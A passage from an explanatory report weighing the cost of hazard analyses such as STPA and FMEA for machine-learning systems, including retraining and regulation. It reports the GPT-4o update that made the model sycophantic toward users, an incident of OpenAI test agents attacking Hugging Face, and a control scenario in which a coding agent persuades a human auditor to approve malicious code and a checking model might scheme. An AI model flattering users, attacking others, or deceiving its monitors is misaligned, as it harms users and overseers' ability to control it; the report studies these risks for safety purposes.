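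For FMEA, the review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that language models speed up writing but rate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, so people have to validate the results. *From Documents to Database* (2025) describes an interactive application that drafts an FMEA from reference documents, which could reduce the time spent on gathering system knowledge as well as on recording. It also cites a 2015 paper by H. C. Cooper, whose title claims that a simple table can find all critical failure modes "in half the time". If that claim is right, engineers can save a lot of time without a language model.

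The most specific estimate is for a related task, writing requirements documents. In *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* (2025), an analyst at an IT consulting company judged that model-written drafts could save 10% to 15% of the time this takes. The drafts were coherent but needed refinement. The estimate is one person's opinion, not a timed result, but the analyst had written such documents by hand.

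A saving of that size is plausible for a small hazard analysis as well. In the earlier estimate of 45 person-hours for one scope, the specialist worked 11. If a model halved the specialist's time and changed nothing else, the company would save 5.5 hours, or 12%. If the model did all of the specialist's work and the reviewers needed no extra time, the company would save at most 24%. The percentage saved could be much larger in an analysis with hundreds of unsafe control actions, where people spend more of their time on individual items.

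Graydon and Lehman likewise regard the thinking as the hard part of assurance arguments, and ask how much a company can save by automating "some typing". A language model can also suggest content, which is more than typing, but a suggestion saves thinking only if the engineer can judge it faster than they could have come up with it.

### The cost of checking

Suppose an engineer needs three minutes to read a loss scenario, compare it with the design and accept or reject it. The 320 scenarios in the example with 20 control actions then take 16 hours to check. If a model produces 1,600 scenarios for the same system, checking them takes 80 hours, far longer than the model takes to generate them.

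To see whether the tool saves time, the company has to compare this with the time it takes to write the scenarios by hand. The following table uses assumed times of ten minutes to write a scenario and seven minutes to correct one.

| Way of working | Scenarios | Average minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers write them all | 320 | 10 | 53 |
| Model writes, engineers check | 320 | 3 | 16 |
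| Model writes, engineers check all and correct half | 320 | 6.5 | 35 |
| Model writes five times as many, engineers check | 1,600 | 3 | 80 |

With these numbers, the tool saves 37 hours if it produces as many scenarios as the engineers would and all of them are good. It saves 18 hours if half need correction, as in the study of ChatGPT-4. If it produces more than about 1,070 scenarios, using it takes longer than having the engineers write their own by hand, even if none needs correction. That limit falls to about 530 if two people have to check every scenario.

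The figure of three minutes per scenario is only an assumption. An engineer can reject a scenario about a satellite in seconds, but may need half an hour and a colleague's help to decide whether a driver could control a skid. The extra scenarios are not necessarily a waste, since one of them could describe an accident that nobody had thought of, but the engineers have to review the whole list to find it.

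The published designs leave reviewers very different amounts to check. Tetteh and colleagues obtained between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system with models from five vendors. At three minutes each, these would take about two to nine hours to check, while the 1,159 hazards for the hiking app would take 58 hours. Hong and colleagues admit that the analysis can quickly become unmanageable. Merging the list into 50 entries reduces the reading to two and a half hours, but a reviewer who sees only those entries can't tell whether the model combined two different hazards or dropped one.

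Comparing several models' output could reduce the checking, because engineers might concentrate on the items where the models disagree. But it is hard to tell when models really disagree. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool compared entries by identifier and reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. The tool now compares the words, but this still misses many paraphrases, and a method that compares meaning matched 43 to 61 percentage points more. Models may also agree because they overlook the same things.

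### What a reviewer cannot see

Structured methods seem well suited to automation. Raeisdanaei and colleagues argue that STPA is especially suitable because the diagram, losses and hazards contain the information the model needs, and each step has a fixed question. A program can also apply every question to every control action without the lapses that fatigue causes in people. Raeisdanaei and colleagues think that models are better at suggesting what can go wrong than at judging how severe or controllable it is. The poor safety ratings in Wu and colleagues' test support the point about judging severity and controllability.

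But the diagram contains only what the engineers already know. A language model given only the diagram can suggest that the detector might fail at night, though it cannot determine whether the training data contained enough night-time images.

Reviewers are also likely to catch errors more easily than omissions. An engineer reading a list for the emergency braking system can see that an entry is wrong, but would have to redo some of the analysis to notice that the list lacks the scenario where the detector mistakes a figure on a billboard for a person.

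Errors can be hard to spot in fluent text. A requirement such as "the alarm must sound within 50 milliseconds" looks careful even if nobody has a reason for the number. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared systems-engineering documents written by language models with experts' versions. A text-comparison program rated the two as very similar, but a manual comparison showed that the models settled on requirements too early, gave unsupported estimates and specified too much.

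Siddique argues that engineers who start from a model's draft tend to search within its categories, focus on verifying what it lists, and doubt any hazard they thought of that it doesn't mention. He guesses that 60% to 70% of their effort goes to verification, leaving the rest for independent search. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule. The theory is untested, but he bases it on research into how people use automation. In a field experiment he cites with 758 consultants, AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the model's abilities.

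A helpful draft from a language model could still lead to a worse analysis. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which the engineers would find 70 on their own and the model would find 50. If they work separately and the model finds 15 of the 30 hazards that the engineers miss, together they find 85. But suppose the engineers read the model's list first and then find only 15 of the 50 hazards missing from it, instead of the 35 they would have found independently. The total is then 65, fewer than the 70 the engineers would have found without the model.

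Having the engineers and the model work separately avoids this problem but saves no analysis time, because the engineers still do the complete analysis and then need more hours to combine the two lists. Siddique also considers limiting the model to formatting, cross-references and templates, which protects the engineers' judgement but saves little work other than recording. He thinks hazards are most likely to be missed when the model drafts and people review, which is also the arrangement that appears to save the most work.

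Graydon and Lehman add that supervising a model is a different task from doing the analysis, and that nobody knows how well people supervise. They want experiments that test the people and the model together. They also suggest that if models have learned common patterns from published work, engineers could use a checklist of those patterns instead, with less effort. The 26 guide words for causes in the lane-centring study are such a checklist and take a few minutes to read.

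In the fourth arrangement Siddique describes, a team finishes its own analysis and then asks a model what is missing. The 2023 experiment gives some reason to think this would work, since ChatGPT found unsafe control actions missing from the experts' published analyses. If Google's engineers had asked a model after their 27-hour analysis of the road-closure program and received 50 suggestions, checking them at three minutes each would have added two and a half hours, or about 9%.

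## How can the cost be weighed against the harm prevented?

Even a quick hazard analysis wastes a company's time if it finds nothing new. To decide whether to pay for one, the company has to compare the cost with the harm it expects to prevent. A short formula shows what it needs to know to do this.

### A break-even test

The expected net benefit of an analysis is:

net benefit = sum over hazards of (chance of a new finding × reduction in the probability of loss × size of the loss) − cost of analysis − cost of mitigation

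A new finding is a hazard that testing, design reviews and other work would miss. The reduction is how much less likely the loss becomes once engineers have dealt with the hazard. If the result is above zero, the analysis is worth more than it costs.

All figures in this example, which has one hazard, are assumed. The analysis takes 200 person-hours at $150 each, or $30,000. It has a 0.3 chance of finding a hazard that everyone else would miss. Fixing that hazard lowers the probability of a $10 million loss from 5% to 3%. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.02 × $10 million = $60,000. After subtracting $30,000 for analysis and $20,000 for mitigation, the expected net benefit to the company is $10,000.

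That margin is thin. The table below changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | In the example | Value at which the net benefit is zero | A worse value | Net benefit at the worse value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of analysis | 200 | 267 | 400 | −$20,000 |
| Cost per hour | $150 | $200 | $250 | −$10,000 |
| Chance of a new finding | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | −$10,000 |
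| Reduction in the probability of loss | 2 points | 1.7 points | 1 point | −$20,000 |
| Size of the loss | $10 million | $8.3 million | $5 million | −$20,000 |
| Mitigation | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | −$20,000 |

The example includes the $20,000 cost of mitigation whether or not the analysis finds anything. If the company spends that money only when there is something to fix, the expected cost of mitigation falls to $6,000 and the net benefit rises to $24,000. But the 200 hours cover a single version of the system, and a company that retrains its model may have to pay for some of those hours again.

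After a pilot, a company can probably predict the hours an analysis will take to within a factor of two, but its estimate of how much the analysis reduces the probability of harm could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the reduction is 0.2 percentage points, the company loses $44,000, and if it is 20 points, the company gains $550,000. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises companies to vary the assumptions in such calculations and see how the outcome changes. That is sensible here because managers for and against the analysis could each find plausible numbers to support their view.

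### What is known about each term

The chance that a hazard analysis will find something new depends on what other work would have missed, so the most useful evidence comes from analyses done after that work. In the Rolls-Royce and MIT studies described earlier, STPA found problems that safety reviews or other methods had missed. The chance can therefore be well above zero, but two cases chosen for publication aren't enough to estimate it for another system.

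The best-known claim about prevented harm is that Google's first pilot would probably have averted at least four major incidents. At the upper estimate of 880 person-hours, the pilot cost $132,000 at $150 an hour. If the claim is right, Google would have recovered that sum, not counting the cost of fixes, as long as the four incidents cost more than $33,000 each on average. That is a low threshold for a company of Google's size. But the claim is retrospective. As Mylius quotes it, the analysis would have prevented the incidents if Google had done it "up-front". Engineers would also have had to recognise the defects as important and fix them in time. Google and Thomas, who made the claim, are also not neutral judges of it.

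A 2021 outage at Google (probably the one with the 30-day delay described earlier) shows how hindsight can make a finding look easier than it was. A program that trims unused computing quotas received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and it cut the quota below what the service needed. In their article for USENIX, Google's engineers write that a wrong usage figure "quickly jumped out" as a possible cause when they analysed the program. That cause is obvious to anyone who has read about the outage, but an engineer working before it happened might have had dozens of other scenarios to consider.

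Better evidence would be hard to collect. Schenker and Hugues (2023), in *You Can't Wait for ROI to Justify Model-Based Design and Analysis*, discuss this problem for a related practice, building computer models of a military system's software and processors early in the design. A fair trial would need two comparable teams, but the early work and the final integration can be five years apart, and a team using a new method is still learning it. If the method works, the defects never appear, so nobody can count them. Schenker and Hugues suggest going through old projects, starting with the defects that took longest to correct, and asking which ones the method could realistically have prevented. This takes little effort, but it relies on the same hindsight as Google's claim. They conclude that adopting the practice may take "a leap of faith". They advocate the practice and so have an interest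 in that conclusion, but their reasons also apply to hazard analysis.

The second term, the reduction in probability, has even less evidence behind it. Google's engineers removed the flaw that could have left a road closure off the map permanently, which cut the probability of that failure to almost nothing. Learned components can rarely be fixed so completely. If the carmaker adds night-time images to the training data, the detector will probably miss fewer people at night, but only tests can show whether the number falls by half or barely changes.

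A company can find a price for the losses from some harms. For example, HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* puts minor ill health with up to a week's absence at £530. No comparable price list covers unequal treatment by a facial recognition system or patients whom doctors turn away because of a score. An analyst who leaves such losses out of the formula in effect prices them at zero.

Incidents can also delay development. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). If a pause like that left 100 people idle, it would waste 8,000 person-hours, or $1.2 million at $150 an hour. This hypothetical figure could be far too high, because staff can turn to other work, or far too low,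 because idle computers and a delayed product may cost more than salaries. A $30,000 analysis would have to lower the probability of a $1.2 million pause by 2.5 percentage points to pay for itself, not counting the cost of any mitigation. Nobody has shown that a hazard analysis would have prevented OpenAI's pause.

A company controls the cost of mitigation more directly than any other term in the formula. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, chart possible remedies by effort and impact, separating quick wins from big projects and "thankless tasks". A company can then skip the remedies that cost more than they are worth. It should also leave the benefits of those remedies out of the formula, since a hazard that nobody fixes is no less likely to cause harm.

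### Do late fixes cost more?

The formula counts only hazards that other work would miss. An early analysis also finds flaws that testing would have caught months later, which saves the company money if those flaws are cheaper to fix at the design stage.

Klein and colleagues use the road-closure program to make this argument. They compare the 26 engineer-hours spent on STPA (about 27 in Google's podcast) with the months of work they estimate would have been needed if the flaws had been found later. For their general claim that late fixes cost far more, they rely on a chart they call a "coarse characterization" and on a study from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University.

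*ROI Analysis of the System Architecture Virtual Integration Initiative* (Hansson, Helton and Feiler, 2020), a study that dates from 2018, estimates a saving of $2.391 billion out of $9.176 billion, or 26.1%, for an aircraft with 27 million lines of code. Engineers would connect detailed models of the software, written in the modelling language AADL, before building it. They would then find errors in the requirements sooner and avoid rework. *Architecture-Centric Virtual Integration Practice with AADL* (Feiler, 2018) attributes the saving to detecting 33% of the errors early.

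A saving of a quarter would easily cover any hazard analysis in this report, but the study is weak evidence for doing one. It is a projection, not a comparison of finished aircraft. It also evaluates a form of computer modelling, and a team doing STPA on a whiteboard would find some of the same errors but miss others, such as a processor that is slightly too slow. The SEI led the work on AADL, so it has an interest in the result. Feiler's slides include one real project, a six-week exercise on the Chinook helicopter that found 20 major integration problems. According to Feiler, the exercise avoided a 12-month delay in a 24-month programme, but that claim also depends on what would have happened without it.

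Estimates of how much more it costs to fix a defect late differ widely, even within the SEI. In an episode of SEI Podcasts (2018), Feiler says that fixing a defect during integration testing costs 300 to 1,000 times as much as fixing it at the start. Schenker and Hugues, who also work at the SEI, put the figure at up to 80 times.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, found little evidence that mistakes take longer to fix the later they are found. They examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged their working time in minutes and recorded when each defect arose and was removed. The median time to deal with a requirements mistake was 13 minutes if a reviewer caught it while the team was still writing the requirements. It was 33 minutes in integration testing and 24 in system testing, but neither difference was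 statistically significant. The only significant increase was for mistakes made during planning, which took 8 minutes in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing. Nine out of ten requirements mistakes took no more than 42 minutes in the early review and no more than 126 in system testing.

Menzies and colleagues also traced where the belief that late fixes are costly came from. Nearly every citation led back to a 1981 book by Barry Boehm and his related works, which used data from large systems of the 1970s. A later paper cited nine references to support the belief, but only one contained data from real projects.

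The result from Menzies and colleagues has limits. The projects were small, with a median of six people and 61 days, and the logs stop before delivery, so they contain no recalls or repairs in the field. About a quarter of the fixes were changes to documentation. The analysis does not separate severe defects from trivial ones, and a design flaw that can kill someone is unlikely to be typical of the defects logged. All the teams used a disciplined development process that the SEI promotes, and two of the four authors work there. Menzies and colleagues accept that late fixes might still carry a penalty in very large systems. They mention participants from IBM and Toshiba who reported that defects in large projects cost more than 100 times as much to fix after delivery, but did not supply the data.

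The choice of multiple can affect the result of the break-even example more than everything else in it. Suppose the analysis also finds five flaws that testing would have found anyway, and each takes two hours to fix at the design stage.

| Cost of a late fix | Basis | Hours saved | Net benefit of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times an early fix | Largest increase in median times, from Menzies and colleagues | 20 | $13,000 |
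| 80 times | Upper figure from Schenker and Hugues | 790 | $128,500 |
| 300 times | Lower figure from SEI Podcasts | 2,990 | $458,500 |

A company should therefore choose the multiple to suit the kind of fix. The FMEA row for the braking system proposed two remedies, more night-time images and a radar. Adding a radar to the design costs very little, but fitting one to cars already on the road would be very expensive. More images may cost roughly the same early or late, except that adding them late requires another round of training and testing. Early analysis therefore probably saves the most when a hazard requires different hardware or a different division of tasks between the software and its users. This is a guess, because neither the SEI's study nor that of Menzies and colleagues is about machine learning.

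### Gross disproportion

The break-even test treats a dollar of cost and a dollar of prevented harm as equal, but British safety law does not. It requires companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The leading case, as HSE explains, is *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, which concerned whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it, and that cost counts for less as the risk grows.

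In practice, a company may refuse a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a summary of HSE's position from the British pipeline industry, expresses the test as a formula. A measure is not worth doing if:

costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor

The disproportion factor is greater than one, but the law does not set its value. HSE has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross and judges each case separately. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

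In the example, if the whole $10 million loss is harm to the public, the expected benefit is $60,000. If mitigation costs $20,000, the number of hours the company could be required to spend increases with the factor.

| Disproportion factor | Highest justified total cost | Highest justified hours of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary break-even) | $60,000 | 267 |
| 2 | $120,000 | 667 |
| 3 | $180,000 | 1,067 |
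| 10 | $600,000 | 3,867 |

The test therefore strongly favours safety but still limits how much a company must spend. Under *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for hazardous industrial sites, companies must also subtract their own savings, such as the avoided cost of replacing damaged plant, from the cost of a measure instead of counting them as benefits. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) If $4 million of the loss in the example fell on the company, its expected saving of $24,000 would reduce the cost from $50,000 to $26,000. The company would then compare that $26,000 with the $36,000 of benefit to others.

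Applying the test to a hazard analysis takes some interpretation, because the law concerns measures that reduce risk, and an analysis reduces none until somebody acts on it. But a company can hardly argue that a remedy is too expensive if it never looked for the hazard. HSE also expects the assessment to be proportionate, which gives a small firm with a low-risk product some protection against demands for a 1,000-hour study.

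According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, inspectors decide the great majority of cases by asking whether a company follows established good practice, and reserve cost-benefit analysis for high-hazard, complex or novel situations. Many machine-learning systems would count as novel, so their developers may have less established practice to follow and more need for the uncertain numbers discussed above.

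### When the possible loss is enormous

Some people would reject this calculation for a system that could kill many people. If the loss in the example were $1 billion instead of $10 million, the expected benefit would be $6 million, making the analysis's $30,000 cost look trivial. A large enough loss would justify any number of hours under this formula.

A large enough potential loss would justify any safety measure that might help, not only hazard analysis. Suppose the same 200 hours, spent on extra test driving instead, would have a 0.5 chance of revealing a missed hazard, and fixing it would reduce the probability of loss by 1.5 percentage points. With a $10 million loss, the driving is worth $75,000 and the analysis $60,000. With a $1 billion loss, they are worth $7.5 million and $6 million. The driving is worth 25% more in both cases, because the size of the loss multiplies both values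 equally. A severe potential loss is a good reason to spend more on safety, but it does not show that hazard analysis is the best way to spend the money.

The opportunity cost of a hazard analysis is the benefit of the best alternative. NASA's *ROI Example* illustrates the savings from one alternative, independent software testing, using figures that NASA calls hypothetical. In the example, independent testers find 15 bugs that would otherwise have reached operations, where each costs $10,000 to fix instead of $1,000. That saves $135,000, enough to pay for 900 hours of testing at $150 an hour. A manager could compare this with the $60,000 from the hazard analysis and choose testing, but both figures depend entirely on their assumptions. The company would need to compare the two using its own records of what its testers and analysts find per hour.

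Even a rich company has to choose how to divide its effort, because the engineer who best understands the detector is needed in the analysis sessions, at the test track and on the team that monitors cars in use, and has limited time before the release. It often makes sense to split that time between activities. If the first 100 hours of each activity find most of what 200 would, 100 hours of analysis and 100 of testing will reduce the risk more than 200 of either.

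Severity matters more directly when the harm is also rare. Suppose a dangerous scene, such as a life-size figure on a billboard at a bend, occurs once in ten million kilometres. A test car averaging 50 kilometres an hour covers 10,000 kilometres in 200 hours, so it has about a 0.1% chance of encountering such a scene in that time. Monitoring after release will eventually reveal the problem, but the first report may be of a crash. An analyst could think of the billboard in an afternoon, and the test team could then put up a similar one at the track and see whether the car brakes.

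## Must the analysis be repeated each time a model is retrained?

A hazard analysis describes the system as it was when the analysts finished their work. If a developer retrains its model every week and each version needs a new analysis, the developer would have to pay the costs described in the earlier sections every week, which few companies would do.

Mylius expects upkeep to be much cheaper. He argues that a company can reuse many parts of an STPA for other threats, deployments and perhaps even products, which spreads the initial cost. In their case studies, however, Rismani and colleagues repeatedly found loss scenarios in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a model does and the safeguards around it do not keep up. They consider such scenarios specific to AI, because analysts have traditionally applied STPA to systems with fixed capabilities. The two views are compatible,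 since retraining affects only some parts of an analysis.

### Which entries survive

Suppose the carmaker retrains the detector in its emergency braking system on new images. The task, the interfaces and each controller's authority (what it may command and who may overrule it) stay the same.

| Part of the analysis | Entry in the braking example | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| STPA: losses and hazards | Injury; the car slows so sharply that a following vehicle cannot stop | Still valid |
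| STPA: control structure | The driver can cancel the controller's braking | Still valid |
| STPA: unsafe control actions | Full braking while the road ahead is clear and another vehicle follows closely | Still valid, though the list may need new contexts |
| STPA: loss scenarios | The detector mistakes a figure on a billboard for a person | Unknown until engineers test the new version |
| FMEA: function, failure mode, effect and severity | The detector reports nobody although a person is there, and the car hits the person | Still valid |
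| FMEA: cause | Few night-time images of people in the training data | Possibly out of date |
| FMEA: occurrence rating | How often the detector misses a person | Needs new test results |
| FMEA: existing control and detection rating | Tests on recorded night drives | Valid only if the recordings stayed out of the training data |

The entries that remain valid after retraining describe what the car must not do. Braking hard on a clear road endangers the driver behind, whichever version of the detector caused it. The loss scenarios are more likely to become outdated because they describe what the detector has learned. New images of billboards may have fixed the billboard error but also taught the detector to ignore real people standing in front of posters. The analysis would then still include the old scenario but not the new one.

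The last row is easy to overlook. One action from the FMEA was to collect more night-time images, and an engineer in a hurry might take them from the recorded night drives. The new detector would then do well on those recordings because it had trained on them, and the test would no longer show how it performs on unfamiliar scenes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warns manufacturers about this problem. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says that test data should be independent of training data and should generally come from different sites.

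Rismani and colleagues explain where in an STPA diagram a reviewer could record a change. If the model's output changes, the reviewer revises a control action. If the model has learned something different, the reviewer revises the controller's internal picture of the process it controls. If the developers evaluate the model differently, the reviewer revises the feedback they receive. The reviewer then knows where to look, but somebody still has to notice that the model behaves differently.

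### New data, a new architecture or a new tool

The table above applies directly to routine retraining, which uses more data of the same kind for the same task. Other changes affect more of the analysis.

An architecture is the arrangement of a network's layers and connections. If the carmaker replaces the detector with a larger network, the control structure may look the same, but the new network may take longer to process each image. The engineers then have to reopen the HAZOP entry on late detections. If the carmaker merges the detector and the braking controller into one network, the link between them disappears, along with the node that the HAZOP team examined. The analysts have to redraw that part of the diagram and analyse it again. The FDA recommends that device makers who change a network's architecture during retraining explain the reason for each change.

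A new capability or tool can affect even the first step of an STPA. Suppose the system learns to steer around people as well as brake for them. Steering is a new control action, so the analysts have to ask STPA's four questions about it. Steering also creates a new hazard, because the car could enter the path of oncoming traffic. A system's authority can change without retraining, as it would if the hospital made its sepsis alarm binding on doctors.

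Ordinary retraining can also give a language model a new capability. Mylius analyses an AI company that uses a coding agent it does not fully trust. A less capable model checks the agent's work, and a human auditor inspects anything suspicious. In one loss scenario, the agent persuades the auditor to approve malicious code. How plausible this is depends on how persuasive the agent is. Training the agent to explain its code more clearly may unintentionally make it more persuasive.

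Mylius also assumes that the checking model cannot scheme, meaning deceive the company in pursuit of its own aims. If the company replaces that model with a stronger one, the diagram stays the same but the assumption may no longer hold. To decide whether an update requires repeating the analysis, a company therefore has to test for any capability that the analysis assumes the model lacks, as well as consider what its developers meant to change.

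### Fifty-two releases a year

A change-impact check is a short review to find which parts of an existing analysis a change has invalidated. For the braking system, two engineers might spend two hours each on it. They would read the list of changes to the training data and settings, look at new test results for the scenarios about the detector, and check whether the assumptions behind the other entries still hold.

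Suppose a company releases a retrained model every week, and a full analysis takes 200 person-hours. The company can either repeat the analysis for every release or do it once, spend four hours checking each later release, and spend 100 hours revising the analysis when a check shows this is necessary.

| Work in one year | Repeat every time | Check and revise |
|---|---|---|
| First analysis | 200 | 200 |
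| 51 later releases | 51 × 200 = 10,200 | 51 × 4 = 204 |
| Two revisions | None | 2 × 100 = 200 |
| Total person-hours | 10,400 | 604 |

Repeating the analysis would take five people working full time all year and cost $1.56 million at $150 an hour. Checking and revising would cost $90,600, about 6% as much. The five people would also have to finish each analysis within a week, before the next version replaced the one they were studying.

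The total of 604 hours assumes that the checks catch both of the updates that matter. If each check has a probability p of catching such an update, the expected number of hours is:

200 + 204 + (2 × p × 100) = 404 + 200p

| Chance of catching a change that matters | Expected hours | Expected missed changes per year | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 604 | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 584 | 0.2 | 19% |
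| 50% | 504 | 1 | 75% |
| 20% | 444 | 1.6 | 96% |

Checks that miss more changes lead to fewer hours of work, because a missed change prompts no revision. Judged by hours alone, the team with the worst checks would therefore look the most efficient. False alarms add work: if the checks also send a tenth of the 49 harmless updates for a 100-hour revision, they add 490 hours. Even with perfect detection, the total is then 1,094 hours, still about a tenth of the time needed to repeat everything.

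If its checks catch half the changes that matter, the company saves about $1.48 million a year compared with repeating the analysis every week, but misses one such change a year on average. Weekly repetition is worth the money only if a missed change costs more than that, assuming a repeated analysis would catch every such change.

A better check is much easier to justify. Suppose spending eight hours on each check instead of four raises the chance of catching a change from 50% to 90%. The expected total rises from 504 to 788 hours, which costs an extra $42,600, and the expected number of missed changes falls from 1 to 0.2. The longer check is worth the money if a missed change costs more than about $53,000, which is a low threshold for a system that can injure people.

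The company may keep missing a change that it missed this week, because its weekly checks are unlikely to be independent. If the team has no test for the behaviour that changed, it will probably miss the change every week. If the checks were independent, each had a 50% chance of finding a lasting change, and each compared the new version with the one that the team originally analysed, the team would need two checks on average to find the change.

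### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o in ChatGPT shows how this can happen. It made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model tried to please users by flattering them, but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

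OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains such a model partly with reward signals, which are scores that make highly rated answers more likely in future. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes intended to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

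OpenAI reviewed the combined model before release. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the company's pre-release tests checked for sycophancy, and it decided to release the model because of the positive results from users.

A diagram of ChatGPT in use would probably have looked the same before and after the update, because users still asked questions and the model still answered them through the same product. A change-impact check limited to new boxes, commands or permissions would have found nothing to revise.

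A diagram of the training process would have changed, because users' ratings now helped determine what the model learned. A reviewer who noticed the new signal could have asked when it would be unsafe, and one answer is when users approve of advice that harms them. This supports the proposal by Qi and colleagues, described earlier, to include the stages of development in an STPA. But this is easy to say with hindsight, and a reviewer at the time might have asked the question and still accepted the test results.

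A longer list of hazards might not have helped either. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, but the company did not measure it before release. An analyst could have written a good loss scenario about sycophancy and then marked it as still under control, because no test showed otherwise.

OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behavioural problems, even when user trials look good. These changes would make its checks more sensitive, but could also delay some harmless updates because a few testers dislike the model's tone.

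The account comes from the company that made the mistake, and it gives no measurement of how much more sycophantic the model became or how many people it harmed. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The case shows that an ordinary update can change a model's behaviour in a way that matters without changing the product around it. A single case can't show how often this happens, so it can't supply the value of p in the formula above.

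It suggests that OpenAI would have been wrong to save time with a four-hour check. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. A company that releases five such updates a year could spend 100 hours reviewing each one, for a total of 500 hours, which is less than the company in the example spends on weekly retraining.

### What regulators let companies skip

Regulators have a similar problem, since they cannot examine every retrained model from the beginning. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to submit a supplementary application when it changes an approved medical device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer that often retrained its software could spend much of its time on applications.

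Congress created an exception in December 2022. Under U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a manufacturer needs no new application for a change that is consistent with a predetermined change control plan FDA has already authorised. The plan contains a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The FDA wants the plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The table applies the 2024 guidance to a hypothetical American version of the sepsis alarm for premature babies.

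| Change to the alarm | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on data from more premature babies, with the same kind of measurements | Yes, this is a typical case |
| Accepting the same measurements from another make of monitor | Yes, in suitable cases |
| Adding the baby's age as an input | Possibly, as a limited change to the inputs |
| Improving the alarm for one subgroup of premature babies | Possibly, after retraining on more data about them |
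| Using the alarm for adults | Almost certainly not, because the intended use would change |

The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to update the device. FDA mentions frequencies ranging from once a year or less to continuous adaptation, so a plan could in principle cover weekly retraining. Whether FDA accepts a particular plan depends on the device's risks and benefits.

For each update, FDA recommends testing the new version against both the original device and the last modified version. Comparing it with the original matters because small losses can accumulate. Suppose the manufacturer accepts any update if the share of infections it detects is at most 0.5 percentage points lower than the previous version's. If every weekly update loses 0.2 points, all of them pass, and after 51 updates the alarm is 10.2 points worse. If the manufacturer also compares each update with the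 original, using the same limit, the third update fails because the total loss has reached 0.6 points.

An update that fails the agreed tests no longer follows the plan, so the manufacturer will probably need a new application to release it. FDA also generally expects an application for a change to the plan itself, such as relaxing the tests.

Under the plan, the manufacturer avoids submitting an application and waiting for a decision on each change, but it still has to collect the data, run the tests and consider the risks. FDA expects it to produce and keep the same information that it would otherwise have submitted.

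FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current edition, keeps the same three parts. It also has a flowchart and explains when a change still needs a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025). The guidance isn't binding, and RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports on a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who looked at devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices were not using a change control plan. Perhaps many of them rarely retrain their models. A plan that saves 51 applications a year is almost certainly worth writing, but one that saves a single application may not be.

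The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems. A provider must generally repeat the conformity assessment, which establishes whether a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. Even when no second assessment is required, the provider must review and update its risk management, including its knowledge of the hazards, throughout the system's life.

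Both sets of rules depend on the provider choosing the right tests in advance. Suppose a developer's change plan allowed a chatbot to be retrained on user feedback, provided that the new version did well in mathematics, coding and user trials. An update like OpenAI's could meet every condition and still be sycophantic.

### Cheap upkeep and false assurance

Mylius's best argument that the analysis is easy to keep up to date is that analysts can trace the effects of a change. He describes a safety case built from the results of an STPA. Its top claim is that the system is safe to deploy. Below that are claims that the company has prevented each loss and each hazard, followed by the unsafe control actions, the loss scenarios and the evidence for each remedy. When something changes, a reviewer can follow the links to the claims that depend on it.

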